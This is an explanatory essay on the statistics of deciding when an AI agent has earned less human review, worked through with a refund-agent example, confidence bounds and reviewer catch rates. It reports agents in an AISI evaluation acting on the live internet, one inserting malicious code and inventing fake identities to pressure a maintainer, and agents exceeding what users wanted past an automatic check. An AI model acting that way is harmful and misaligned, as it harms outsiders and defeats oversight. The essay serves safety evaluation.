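# How much trial evidence justifies giving an AI agent more autonomy

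## The decision to let an agent act with less supervision

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions over several steps, such as running code, sending an email, editing a customer's record or paying out money. Organizations commonly start an agent under supervision, with a person who approves each action or checks the work before it takes effect. Review takes time and money, so once the agent has done well for a while, somebody proposes reducing review. The organization then has to decide from a limited record whether that is safe. How much evidence is enough is a question for statistics and safety engineering as much as for management, and it has no settled answer.

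An agent's *autonomy* is what it may do without prior human approval, and for how long. A *trial* is a limited period or set of tasks in which people check the agent's work before extending its autonomy. The *evidence threshold* is the amount and kind of trial evidence they require for a given extension. They apply it at a *gate*, the point between one stage of autonomy and the next.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. It grades autonomy by the user's role, from operator (least autonomy) through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer (most). Other scales, recorded in the compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026), grade the agent's task performance or its own role. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook for companies, distinguishes autonomy (how far the agent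 chooses its own steps) from authority (what it has permission to do). The definition above covers both, but a trial is mostly relevant to authority.

In practice, people often give agents more autonomy without stating a threshold. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they had moved from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. Some of the shift toward automatic approval may only reflect people changing a default setting.

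### The dimensions of autonomy

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a critical review of agent research, uses three independent dimensions instead of a single scale of autonomy: delegated authority (which changes the system may initiate, and who must authorize them), temporal persistence (whether goals, memory and credentials survive across steps and interruptions) and environmental coupling (how directly actions reach live services, other people or physical equipment). Automated laboratories show why a single scale is inadequate. One system may plan new experiments but need a person to carry out the transfers, while another runs an instrument around the clock but only executes a fixed protocol. A good record for either system is therefore weak evidence about the other.

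Take an agent that issues refunds for a retailer, an invented case with round numbers. In its trial it handles small claims one at a time, and a person approves each payment. Its permissions could widen in several directions, and the trial record supports few of them:

- The firm might let it close accounts as well as pay refunds. The record contains no account closures.
- It might pay by bank transfer instead of store credit. The agent may err no more often than before, but the firm can cancel a credit and may never see a transfer again.
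- A higher payment limit, or access to more customer data, changes the stakes and probably the cases too, since large claims attract different documents and more determined fraud.
- It might work through a queue overnight. A mistake in the first case can then carry into later ones through the agent's memory or through the records it edits.
- Review might move from before payment to afterwards, or to a sample of cases. While a person approved everything, bad refunds that the person caught never left the building, so nobody has learned how quickly the firm would notice one or get the money back.

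General experience with agents does not fill these gaps. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on Anthropic's public programming interface, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified the calls and tended to overcount human involvement, so the 73% figure is an upper bound. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can test a change and usually undo it.

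Permission can be defined as a region across these dimensions rather than a single level. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) call this region a delegation envelope. The agent acts inside it, asks at the boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. Their travel agent may rebook a trip alone only if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. Other envelopes let an agent draft a message but not send it, or isolate a computer but not delete its data. Permission for each step does not imply permission for the whole sequence. An institution may let the same person draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in one workflow. The framework is conceptual, has no data behind it, and comes from two executives of a company that builds such systems. But the World Economic Forum arrives at a similar practice, in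 which each workflow gets its own authorization and any expansion requires new evidence and sign-off.

### Two questions and two errors

A trial must estimate the agent's *failure rate*, the true long-run share of cases in which it fails at what it is allowed to do. It must also give some idea of what the agent could do that nobody has yet seen it do. If the refund agent's tools can access the setting for its own payment limit, a month of correct small refunds is no evidence that it could not change that setting. More cases of the same kind would make the estimate of the failure rate more precise, but would not help establish what else the agent could do.

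The decision-maker can extend autonomy too early or withhold it too long. Armesto and Kolb propose a measure for each error. The false-autonomy rate is the fraction of unauthorized actions that the agent executes without escalating, and the over-escalation rate is the fraction of episodes it escalates although policy would have let it act. They want the two rates reported together, because an agent that escalates everything has a false-autonomy rate of zero but is useless.

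If an agent gets autonomy too early, the firm loses money, and often so do customers or people who never dealt with the agent. If it gets autonomy too late, the firm keeps paying reviewers, and customers wait for answers that the agent had right. Granting autonomy too early tends to cause an identifiable incident that someone can be blamed for. The losses from delay are small in each case and may never be reported, so a manager who fears blame has reason to wait, while one responsible for the budget has reason to grant autonomy sooner. The World Economic Forum's playbook names a deployment owner and a separate risk owner for each agent, and tells organizations to decide in advance what happens when those running the agent and those responsible for its risk cannot agree.

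Anthropic argues that granting autonomy too late is already a common error. It compares the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks worth nearly five hours of human work, and calls the gap a "deployment overhang". Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it concedes that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate is also for a 50% success rate. That rate would be far too low for a refund agent, and the next calculation shows by how much.

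### The break-even failure rate

Suppose a person reviews every proposed refund at a cost of $5. A bad refund costs $10,000, and the reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones. Write b for the cost of review, c for the cost of a failure, d for the share of failures the reviewer catches and p for the agent's failure rate. Without review, each case carries an expected loss of p × c. With review, it carries the fee plus whatever slips through, b + p × (1 − d) × c. Removing review pays when

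p × c < b + p × (1 − d) × c,

and subtracting the last term from both sides leaves

p × d × c < b.

The left side is the loss that review prevents per case, and the right side is the cost of review per case. For the refund agent, p must be below 5 / (0.8 × 10,000) = 0.0625%, or one bad refund in 1,600. At exactly that rate, a case costs $6.25 with or without review.

The quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming applied the same reasoning to factory inspection. According to Michel Baudin's blog (2017), he set the break-even defect rate between no inspection and full inspection at the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. His ratio leaves out d, which amounts to assuming that the inspector catches every defect. *Inspecting Supplier Material*, SPC for Excel's guide to the same rule, also assumes that the factory tests the final product before it leaves.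 A refund agent without review has no such second test, so a wrong refund is paid before anyone checks it.

The threshold moves a long way when the inputs do:

| Refund agent | Review cost (b) | Share caught (d) | Cost of a failure (c) | Break-even failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | $5 | 80% | $10,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| Reviewer who misses nothing | $5 | 100% | $10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
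| Tired reviewer | $5 | 40% | $10,000 | 1 in 800 |
| Specialist review | $50 | 80% | $10,000 | 1 in 160 |
| Firm recovers 90% of the money | $5 | 80% | $1,000 | 1 in 160 |
| Others lose a further $90,000 | $5 | 80% | $100,000 | 1 in 16,000 |

Dropping review too soon can cost far more than keeping it too long. Over 10,000 cases a month, review costs $50,000. If the agent's true failure rate is 0.02%, review prevents $16,000 of loss on average, so keeping it wastes $34,000. If the true rate is 0.5%, dropping review lets through $400,000 of loss that the reviewers would have stopped. Needless review never wastes more than $5 a case, but the loss from dropping it too soon grows with the failure rate. That is a reason to ask for more than a low average failure rate in the trial, since a few hundred clean cases are compatible with a true rate well above the break-even rate of 1 in 1,600.

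### What the formula leaves out

The row for the tired reviewer is troubling because, under the formula, a worse reviewer is removed sooner, although improving the review may be the better remedy. The value of d can also change. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as escalated cases pile up, so the best cut-off for escalation depends on how much they have already reviewed. In the sensitivity analysis of *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying agents in companies, the achievable share of the reliability range depended on the assumed quality of human review, not the agent's capability. A firm can measure d instead of assuming it by adding known-bad cases to the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

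Review has drawbacks beyond the fee. Reviewers sometimes change correct outputs for no good reason, which Lonkar (2026) treats as a separate outcome in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a theoretical framework without test results. With the refund agent, this means that a reviewer wrongly denies money to customers who were owed it. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds waiting time, because every minute spent on one case delays the others in the queue. If the delay costs $3 a case, b becomes $8 and the break-even rate rises to 1 in 1,000.

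Other omissions have the opposite effect, biasing the formula toward too little review. It treats each case separately, ignoring how one bad refund might affect the next decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors that spread. If a is the share of actions that go unreviewed, b the cost of reviewing an action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action and β the strength of propagation, the cost per action is b(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa). When β is zero, the cheapest choice is to review every action or none, as in Deming's rule. When β is positive and h is below b, the cheapest unreviewed share can fall in between, at a = (b − h) / (2βh). In the paper's example, the optimum leaves 78% of actions unreviewed when harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is four-fifths. The simple formula would have dropped review altogether in both cases.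 These results depend on an assumed β, which a firm would struggle to estimate, but the case for keeping some review after the break-even point does not depend on its exact value.

### Harm that is irreversible or falls on others

The formula treats a failure as a loss that can be settled by paying for it. That works tolerably for a refund, but much less well when a fraudster redirects money owed to another customer or the agent exposes an identity document. If the firm counts only its own $10,000 loss and outsiders lose another $90,000, it will remove review at failure rates up to ten times what the full cost permits. Including the outsiders' losses in c corrects the calculation but leaves a problem of consent, because the firm keeps the savings from removing review while other people carry the risk. For this reason, Zhu and Cai distinguish the people affected by an agent from those who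 delegate to it, and hold that those affected need their own channels for notice, contestation and remedy.

The formula is even less reliable when harm is irreversible, because recovery can't reduce c, and for the gravest outcomes c is a guess. At $10 million a failure, the break-even rate is 1 in 1.6 million, which no ordinary trial could confirm, and a tenfold error in c changes that rate tenfold. A rule based on the kind of action is cruder but safer here. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* leaves low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and keeps human review for those that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) goes further. It places agents on a sliding scale of autonomy, argues that risk rises along it, and rejects full autonomy, which on that view no trial record could justify.

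Below that extreme, Armesto and Kolb would let an agent act alone only if the probability that its action meets every condition on task, evidence, method and authority reaches a threshold, which may rise but never fall as the action becomes more serious. They don't specify how the threshold changes with severity. The break-even formula suggests one possibility, a required success rate of 1 − b / (d × c), which is 99.375% when a failure costs $1,000, 99.9375% at $10,000 and 99.99375% at $100,000. The two measures are not interchangeable, because Armesto and Kolb's probability applies to a single action and the success rate applies to a long run of actions. But both rule out a single evidence threshold for all agents, or even for all of one agent's actions.

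The threshold depends on values that somebody has to choose, so the timing of that choice matters. Lonkar wants acceptance limits fixed before anyone examines the test results. A refund agent that fails once in 1,100 cases misses the threshold if review costs $5 but meets it if review costs $8, and a firm that wants the agent to pass could add the extra $3 by counting waiting time as part of the cost of review.

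## What a run of successes proves

Suppose the refund agent handles 250 cases under review and the reviewers find nothing wrong. Its observed failure rate is zero, but its true rate may not be. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of handling 250 without a failure. The *upper bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the record, is therefore more useful than the observed rate.

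If each case fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. An agent with a higher failure rate would complete all n tasks less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

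The table's last two columns use the failure rates from the earlier cost comparison. Review wastes the firm's money at a failure rate of 0.02%, but the firm badly needs it at 0.5%.

| Clean cases (n) | Upper bound | Rule of three | Chance of a clean trial if the true rate is 0.02% | Chance if it is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 99% | 86% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 95% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 82% | 0.7% |
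| 4,792 | 0.0625% | 0.0626% | 38% | almost none |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% | 14% | almost none |

To show that the agent's failure rate is below the break-even rate of 1 in 1,600, the firm needs 4,792 cases without a failure, or 4,800 by the rule of three. At $5 a review, the trial costs about $24,000, and a firm with 10,000 cases a month could finish it in two weeks.

An agent that fails in 0.5% of cases, eight times the break-even rate, has a 29% chance of completing 250 cases without a failure. The 4,792-case trial would almost certainly expose that agent, but it would also reject the good agent 62% of the time, because an agent with a 0.02% failure rate is more likely than not to fail at least once in 4,792 cases.

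The calculation also depends on assumptions that can't be checked by counting cases. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) names two of them: the tester recognizes every failure, and each kind of case occurs as often in testing as in real use. A third assumption is that the cases are independent of each other.

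### Trials with some failures

When a trial contains k failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer falls to 5%. With one failure, for example, the equation becomes

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

This is the exact binomial, or Clopper-Pearson, method. To stay below 1 in 1,600, the refund agent may fail once in about 7,590 cases, twice in 10,070 or three times in 12,410. A firm that decides beforehand to run 10,070 cases and allow two failures will pass the good agent about 67% of the time instead of 38%, with the same 5% risk of passing an agent that fails at the break-even rate.

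Many AI evaluations use a simpler method, an interval that extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, which is only an approximation for small samples. If the agent never fails, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width, so 30 clean cases would seem to prove the agent perfect. *Position* (2025), a paper on error bars for language-model evaluations, shows that in small samples these intervals contain the true value less often than they should. It recommends Bayesian intervals or Wilson's interval, a better approximation from 1927. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) scores each method by the width of its interval plus a penalty when the interval misses the true value. On small pass-or-fail evaluations, Wilson's interval and a Bayesian one named after Harold Jeffreys score best.

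That is good advice for reporting a result, but it is less suited to a gate, because the score penalizes a miss on either side, while the firm mainly worries about a bound that is too low. In a trial with no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound falls below 1 in 1,600 after about 4,330 cases, but an agent that fails at exactly that rate has a 6.7% chance of getting through that many without a failure. The exact method keeps this risk at or below 5% but needs about 460 more cases.

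### Failures refute faster than successes confirm

An agent at the break-even rate has a 5% chance of making its first bad refund within the first 82 cases. A failure that early is therefore about as strong evidence against the agent as 4,792 clean cases are for it. Two failures within the first 568 cases are equally strong evidence against it.

A recent incident shows the same asymmetry. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organizations. Their task was to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, but AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake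 identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it.

The behavior occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. That interval is too wide for a good estimate, but it rules out many reassuring claims. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing ten or more cases would be below one in a million. Confirming a rate below 1% with 95% confidence would have taken 299 clean runs.

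The breakdown by model is less conclusive. Nine of the ten runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total, so the interval for its rate is 10% to 36%. The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs in total. The remaining five models had no such run in 44, so the upper bound on their combined rate is 6.6%. If those 44 runs were split equally, each model had about nine, and the upper bound for any single model would be around 28%.

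All these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind, and several runs shared a faulty prompt. The rate also applies only to that test, and AISI cannot yet tell how likely the behavior is elsewhere. But one confirmed case is enough to refute a claim that an agent would never behave this way.

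### Bayesian estimates and the prior

An upper bound of 0.0625% means that an agent with a higher failure rate would rarely have done so well. The probability that this agent's failure rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95%. To calculate that probability, the firm needs a *prior*, a distribution of how likely each failure rate was before the trial, which it can combine with the record using Bayes' theorem.

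The simplest choice is a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance that the true rate exceeds p after n clean cases is then (1 − p)^(n + 1), so the refund agent needs 4,791 clean cases, one fewer than with the classical method. Littlewood and Wright (1997) prove that the two methods always differ by exactly one case under this prior, in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. Their example was software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, with a target of 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Meeting that target takes 4,603 clean tests by the classical method and 4,602 by the Bayesian one.

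The Bayesian method can also predict. Averaging (1 − p)^m over the updated distribution gives the chance that the next m cases will all be clean, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance of at least one failure is therefore

m / (n + m + 1).

After 250 clean cases, there is a 50% chance of at least one failure in the next 250. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same rule for running time: a system that has worked for t hours has an even chance of working for another t hours. A refund agent that has passed its 4,792-case trial has a 68% chance of paying at least one bad refund in the next month of 10,000 cases.

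That need not be a reason to keep the reviewers. The expected failure rate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.021% here, or two bad refunds a month. In the break-even formula, average cost depends on the expected rate, which falls below 1 in 1,600 after about 1,600 clean cases. The other 3,200 reduce the risk that the true rate is much higher than expected. A firm that could absorb the losses from a few bad months might reasonably stop at 1,600, while one that could not, or whose customers would bear the loss, has reason to continue the trial.

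Both figures depend on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, reduces the 95% requirement from 4,791 clean cases to about 3,070. But an agent at the break-even rate would pass that shorter trial 15% of the time. A prior equivalent to 3,000 earlier clean cases would leave fewer than 1,800 to run. That prior could be fair if the same agent had handled 3,000 similar cases elsewhere, but a firm could just as easily choose it because the vendor has a good reputation.

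### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few people can supply a whole prior distribution with any confidence. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that the experts who judge probabilities well, such as weather forecasters and bookmakers, make predictions daily and soon learn whether they were right. Software assessors see few products and seldom learn a product's true failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference therefore requires only one or two beliefs, and uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the worst prediction.

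Bishop and colleagues work out the case with no test data. An assessor is confident, with a remaining doubt of x, that the failure rate is no higher than y. In the worst case, the rate is exactly y if the assessor is right, and the system fails every time if the assessor is wrong. The chance that the next case fails is then at most

y × (1 − x) + x = x + y − xy.

If a manager remembers only that the refund agent is "below 1 in 1,600 with 95% confidence", the doubt x is 0.05 and the failure bound y is 0.000625. The worst-case chance of a bad refund is then 5.06%, about 80 times the break-even rate. Almost all of that comes from the 5% doubt, so a stricter failure target would hardly help. The manager would do better to go back to the full trial record, which contains much more information about the failure rate.

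Strigini and Povyakalo combine test results with a single judgement from an assessor, the probability that the software has no relevant faults. They then find the worst possible failure rate for the case in which it does have some. If the assessor's probability is 50% and the system has run for a year without failure, the chance of a second year without failure is above 80% even in the worst case. If the probability is 90%, that chance is above 95%.

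A pessimistic prior can lead to an optimistic conclusion. Suppose an assessor assumes that the software is either perfect or fails nearly every time. A single success then almost rules out the bad possibility and seems to prove the software perfect. The most cautious conclusion comes from a prior between these extremes, where faults are rare enough to go unnoticed in the test but common enough to matter afterwards.

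Later work applies the method to driverless cars. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) combines road tests with evidence gathered before them, because road tests alone would take too many miles to be feasible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that a system will operate without failure in future, across collections of priors. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version called confidence bootstrapping, in which a small early deployment limits the risk and its failure-free record justifies a larger deployment.

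The starting belief is hard to justify for an agent built on a language model. Strigini and Povyakalo have in mind software simple enough that analysis or proof might show it to be free of faults. Nobody can offer comparable grounds for a 50% chance that a language model will never approve a bad refund. The worst-case reasoning still works with a weaker belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but its predictions are much weaker.

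### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Some systems need failure rates far below 1 in 1,600. Littlewood and Strigini start from a common requirement for airliners, fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By their even-chance rule, an assessor with no prior belief would have to see a billion failure-free hours to give even odds of another billion. A shorter test is enough only if the assessor was nearly convinced beforehand that the system met the requirement.

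Finding and fixing faults during testing helps less and less. In one military control system, the test time needed rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. The common faults had shown up first, and each later fix removed a rarer one. A good development method doesn't provide enough assurance either. If a method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the uniform prior still gives the eleventh a 1/12 chance of failure, far above one in a billion.

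Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, reached the same conclusion in the same year. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculate that a test of one copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before the system failed. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average to 114 years.

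For the $10 million failure considered earlier, the firm needs 4.8 million clean cases. At 10,000 a month, collecting them would take 40 years, and reviewing them would cost $24 million.

One reply is to test faster than real life, which Butler and Finelli accept for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their million years shrink to 1.3. A refund agent is such a system because the firm can run many copies at once on old or simulated cases. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, their look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the automatic check of each answer is right. If that check misses one kind of bad refund, running 4.8 million cases instead of 4,800 will not reveal it.

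Littlewood and Strigini also reject a common reading of their first paper, that no software can be shown to fail less often than about once in 10,000 uses. They had set no universal limit, because what a test can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can collect. Some engineers conclude instead that they should stop using failure probabilities for software and rely on good practice. Littlewood and Strigini answer that choosing between two sets of practices still requires judging which leads to fewer accidents, which is a judgment about probability.

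The most practical response is to lower the reliability the software needs. Bishop and colleagues recount that experts at the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England could not agree that the software for the main protection system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed it up, and later testing supported that figure. A payment cap would serve the same purpose for the refund agent. If the cap reduces the cost of a failure from $10,000 to $1,000, the firm needs 478 clean cases instead of 4,792.

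### Retries and picking the best agent

The figures so far assume one agent and one trial, whose length the firm chose beforehand. But firms usually retest an agent that fails. An agent at exactly the break-even rate passes a 4,792-case trial 5% of the time, so its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system will eventually pass if it can repeat the same test often enough, even if nobody fixes anything.

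After a failure, someone usually changes the agent, and the team will say that the count should restart from zero. The reactor's regulator took this view and thought it cautious, since the repaired software got no credit for its earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright show that it can be too lenient, because it also ignores the failure. They instead count the tests from before and after the repair together. For 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, one failure raises the required total from 4,602 tests to 6,635. If the failure came on the 1,000th test, the repaired software must pass another 5,635, which is more than the original trial required.

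Under their first rule, a failure late in the trial requires less than a full new trial, which they think is too lenient for safety-critical systems. They prefer to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. Then even a failure on the last of the 4,602 tests leads to a longer second trial of 4,627 tests. Neither rule accounts for the possibility that a repair makes the software worse. That is a serious omission for agents, because a new prompt or underlying model may change behavior on every kind of case, including those the old version got right.

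Choosing among several agents has the same effect as retrying. If a firm tests ten prompts or models, all at the break-even rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one has a clean trial and looks like the winner. The firm can require more evidence from each candidate, which for ten candidates means about 8,475 clean cases each. It is usually cheaper to pick the winner and then give it a new 4,792-case trial, without counting the cases used to select it.

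### Stopping early and looking often

Checking a trial every day is harmless as long as the agent has had no failures. The risk of wrongly passing it rises if the firm responds to a failure by extending the trial until the figures look good again. Suppose the firm passes the agent at 4,792 cases with no failures, 7,590 with one, 10,070 with two or 12,410 with three, whichever comes first. Each test alone has a 5% error rate, but together they pass an agent at the break-even failure rate nearly 11% of the time. If the firm could keep extending the trial without limit, such an agent would be certain to pass eventually.

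The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The firm chooses a failure rate it would reject, say 1 in 1,600, and one it would accept, say 1 in 16,000. After every case, it calculates how many times more probable the record so far is under the acceptable rate than under the unacceptable one. It accepts the agent when this ratio reaches 19, rejects it when the ratio falls to 1/19, and otherwise continues the trial. Those limits keep the chance of accepting an agent with the unacceptable rate, and of rejecting one with the acceptable rate, to about 5% each.

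For the refund agent, each clean case raises the ratio by about 0.056%, and each failure divides it by ten. With no failures, the agent passes after about 5,230 cases, and each failure adds another 4,090 to that number. A second failure within the first 2,950 cases ends the trial with a rejection. An agent at the good rate needs about 6,600 cases on average, compared with 10,070 for a fixed-length trial with similar error rates.

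Wald's test requires the firm to follow its stopping rule, but a *confidence sequence* lets the firm stop at any time, even if it does so because it likes the latest result. It provides an interval after every case, with at least a 95% chance that all of these intervals contain the true failure rate. One way to build such a sequence is to calculate how probable the record is under each possible failure rate, then average these probabilities over many rates. The firm permanently discards a rate once the average is 20 times the record's probability under that rate. The true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being discarded.

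The number of clean cases needed depends on which failure rates the average covers. If it covers all rates from 0 to 100% equally, the refund agent needs about 20,700 clean cases to rule out the break-even rate of 1 in 1,600. If it covers only rates below 1 in 1,600, about 7,200 are enough. Wald's test needs fewer cases for a single decision about whether to extend the agent's autonomy. The extra cases are easier to justify if the firm plans to keep counting after it extends that autonomy, with no planned end to the trial.

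## Whether the trial record is accurate and carries over

The requirement of 4,792 clean cases assumes that someone noticed every bad refund in the trial and that later cases will resemble those the agent has handled. Neither assumption is exactly true, and a longer trial would not make either one true.

### Reviewers who approve by habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic planted a harmful command to test whether they had.

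A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. They also worked in a test environment where a mistake could not damage anything of their own, so an employee guarding company money might do better. Anthropic had an interest in a low figure, since the post announces that an automatic check will replace these requests by default. But even a rate four times as high, about 54%, would be well below the 80% catch rate assumed for the refund reviewers.

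Refund reviewers also see mostly good proposals. If the agent fails once in 1,600 cases, a reviewer who handles 100 a day sees a bad refund about every 16 working days.

### The bound when reviewers miss failures

If reviewers catch a share d of failures, the chance that a case appears in the record as a failure is p × d. A clean record of n cases therefore limits p × d, rather than p, to about 3/n. The upper bound on the failure rate becomes

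p = 3 / (n × d).

With d at 80%, the refund agent needs about 6,000 clean cases to show a rate below 1 in 1,600.

| Share of failures caught (d) | Clean cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,600 | Upper bound after 6,000 clean cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,800 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 80% | 6,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 40% | 12,000 | 1 in 800 |
| 13.6% (the paid testers) | 35,300 | 1 in 272 |
| 5% (the testers after 50 requests) | 96,000 | 1 in 100 |

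The break-even rule makes this problem easy to miss. The rule is to remove review when p × d is below b / c, and the trial measures exactly that product, p × d, so 6,000 clean cases satisfy the rule whatever d is. If the reviewers were as inattentive as the paid testers, those cases would show that review prevents no more than $5 of loss per case, but the agent could still be issuing one bad refund in every 272 cases, a loss of about $37 per case.

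The firm therefore has to measure d, for instance by planting bad refunds, which have to be as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch 40 out of 50, the lower 95% limit on d is about 68%, which raises the requirement to about 7,000 clean cases. The limit on d and the bound on p each have a 5% chance of being wrong, so the firm can be only 90% confident in the combined result.

### Automatic graders

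Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the commands planted in the tester study, and its rate did not fall as sessions got longer. But an automatic grader's catch rate depends on the kind of failure. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With only 52 real actions, the exact 95% confidence interval for the 17% figure runs from about 8% to 30%.

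In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorize overwriting a project's history. Such an error can recur in every similar case. A refund grader that accepts any customer's claim of earlier approval from a colleague could pass every fraud of that type, and clean cases, however many, would not reveal the error.

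A person could recheck a random sample of the cases the grader passed, but this is slow. If the agent fails once in 1,600 cases and the grader catches 80% of failures, only about one passed case in 8,000 is bad. Planting many kinds of bad refund tests the grader much sooner, but only on the kinds that someone has thought of.

### Raw and corrected success

A failure can also be missing from the record because someone fixed it. Suppose the agent proposes a $900 refund for a $90 item, and the reviewer corrects the amount and approves it. If the firm logs only the payment, the record shows a success.

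Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, separates the agent's raw success rate, before anyone corrects its work, from the corrected rate of the whole system. If the raw rate is r and the reviewer catches and fixes a share d of errors, the corrected rate is

r + (1 − r) × d.

In his example, a raw rate of 66.7% and a catch rate of 70% give a corrected rate of 90%, so the agent looks 35% better than it is. He calls the ratio between the corrected and raw rates the masking index. In his simulations, a policy that relied on the corrected rate granted 36% too much authority. The simulator uses the same assumptions as the theory, so the 36% figure illustrates the theory but isn't evidence about real organizations.

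Only the raw success rate, measured before reviewers correct the agent's work, shows how well the agent performs on its own. The corrected rate rises when reviewers catch more mistakes, even if the agent gets no better, and it no longer applies once the agent works without them.

The masking index is a poor warning when failures are rare. If the refund agent fails in 0.5% of cases and reviewers fix 80% of those failures, the success rate rises from 99.5% to 99.9% and the index is only 1.004, even though the agent's failure rate is five times the rate customers experience. When failures are this rare, the firm should compare failure rates instead.

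To measure the raw rate, the firm can save each proposal before a reviewer opens it. It can also run the agent in a shadow channel, where a person decides the same case without seeing the agent's answer. Azevedo warns that even then the firm can only infer the catch rate from the errors reviewers found, which may not be typical of those they missed.

### Easy cases, changing cases and fraud

Firms often start an agent on simple work. Suppose the refund agent fails in 0.02% of simple claims and 0.5% of disputed ones. If 5% of claims in the trial are disputed, its overall failure rate is 0.044%, below the break-even rate of 0.0625%. If the share of disputed claims later rises to 20%, the overall rate rises to 0.116%, although the agent is unchanged.

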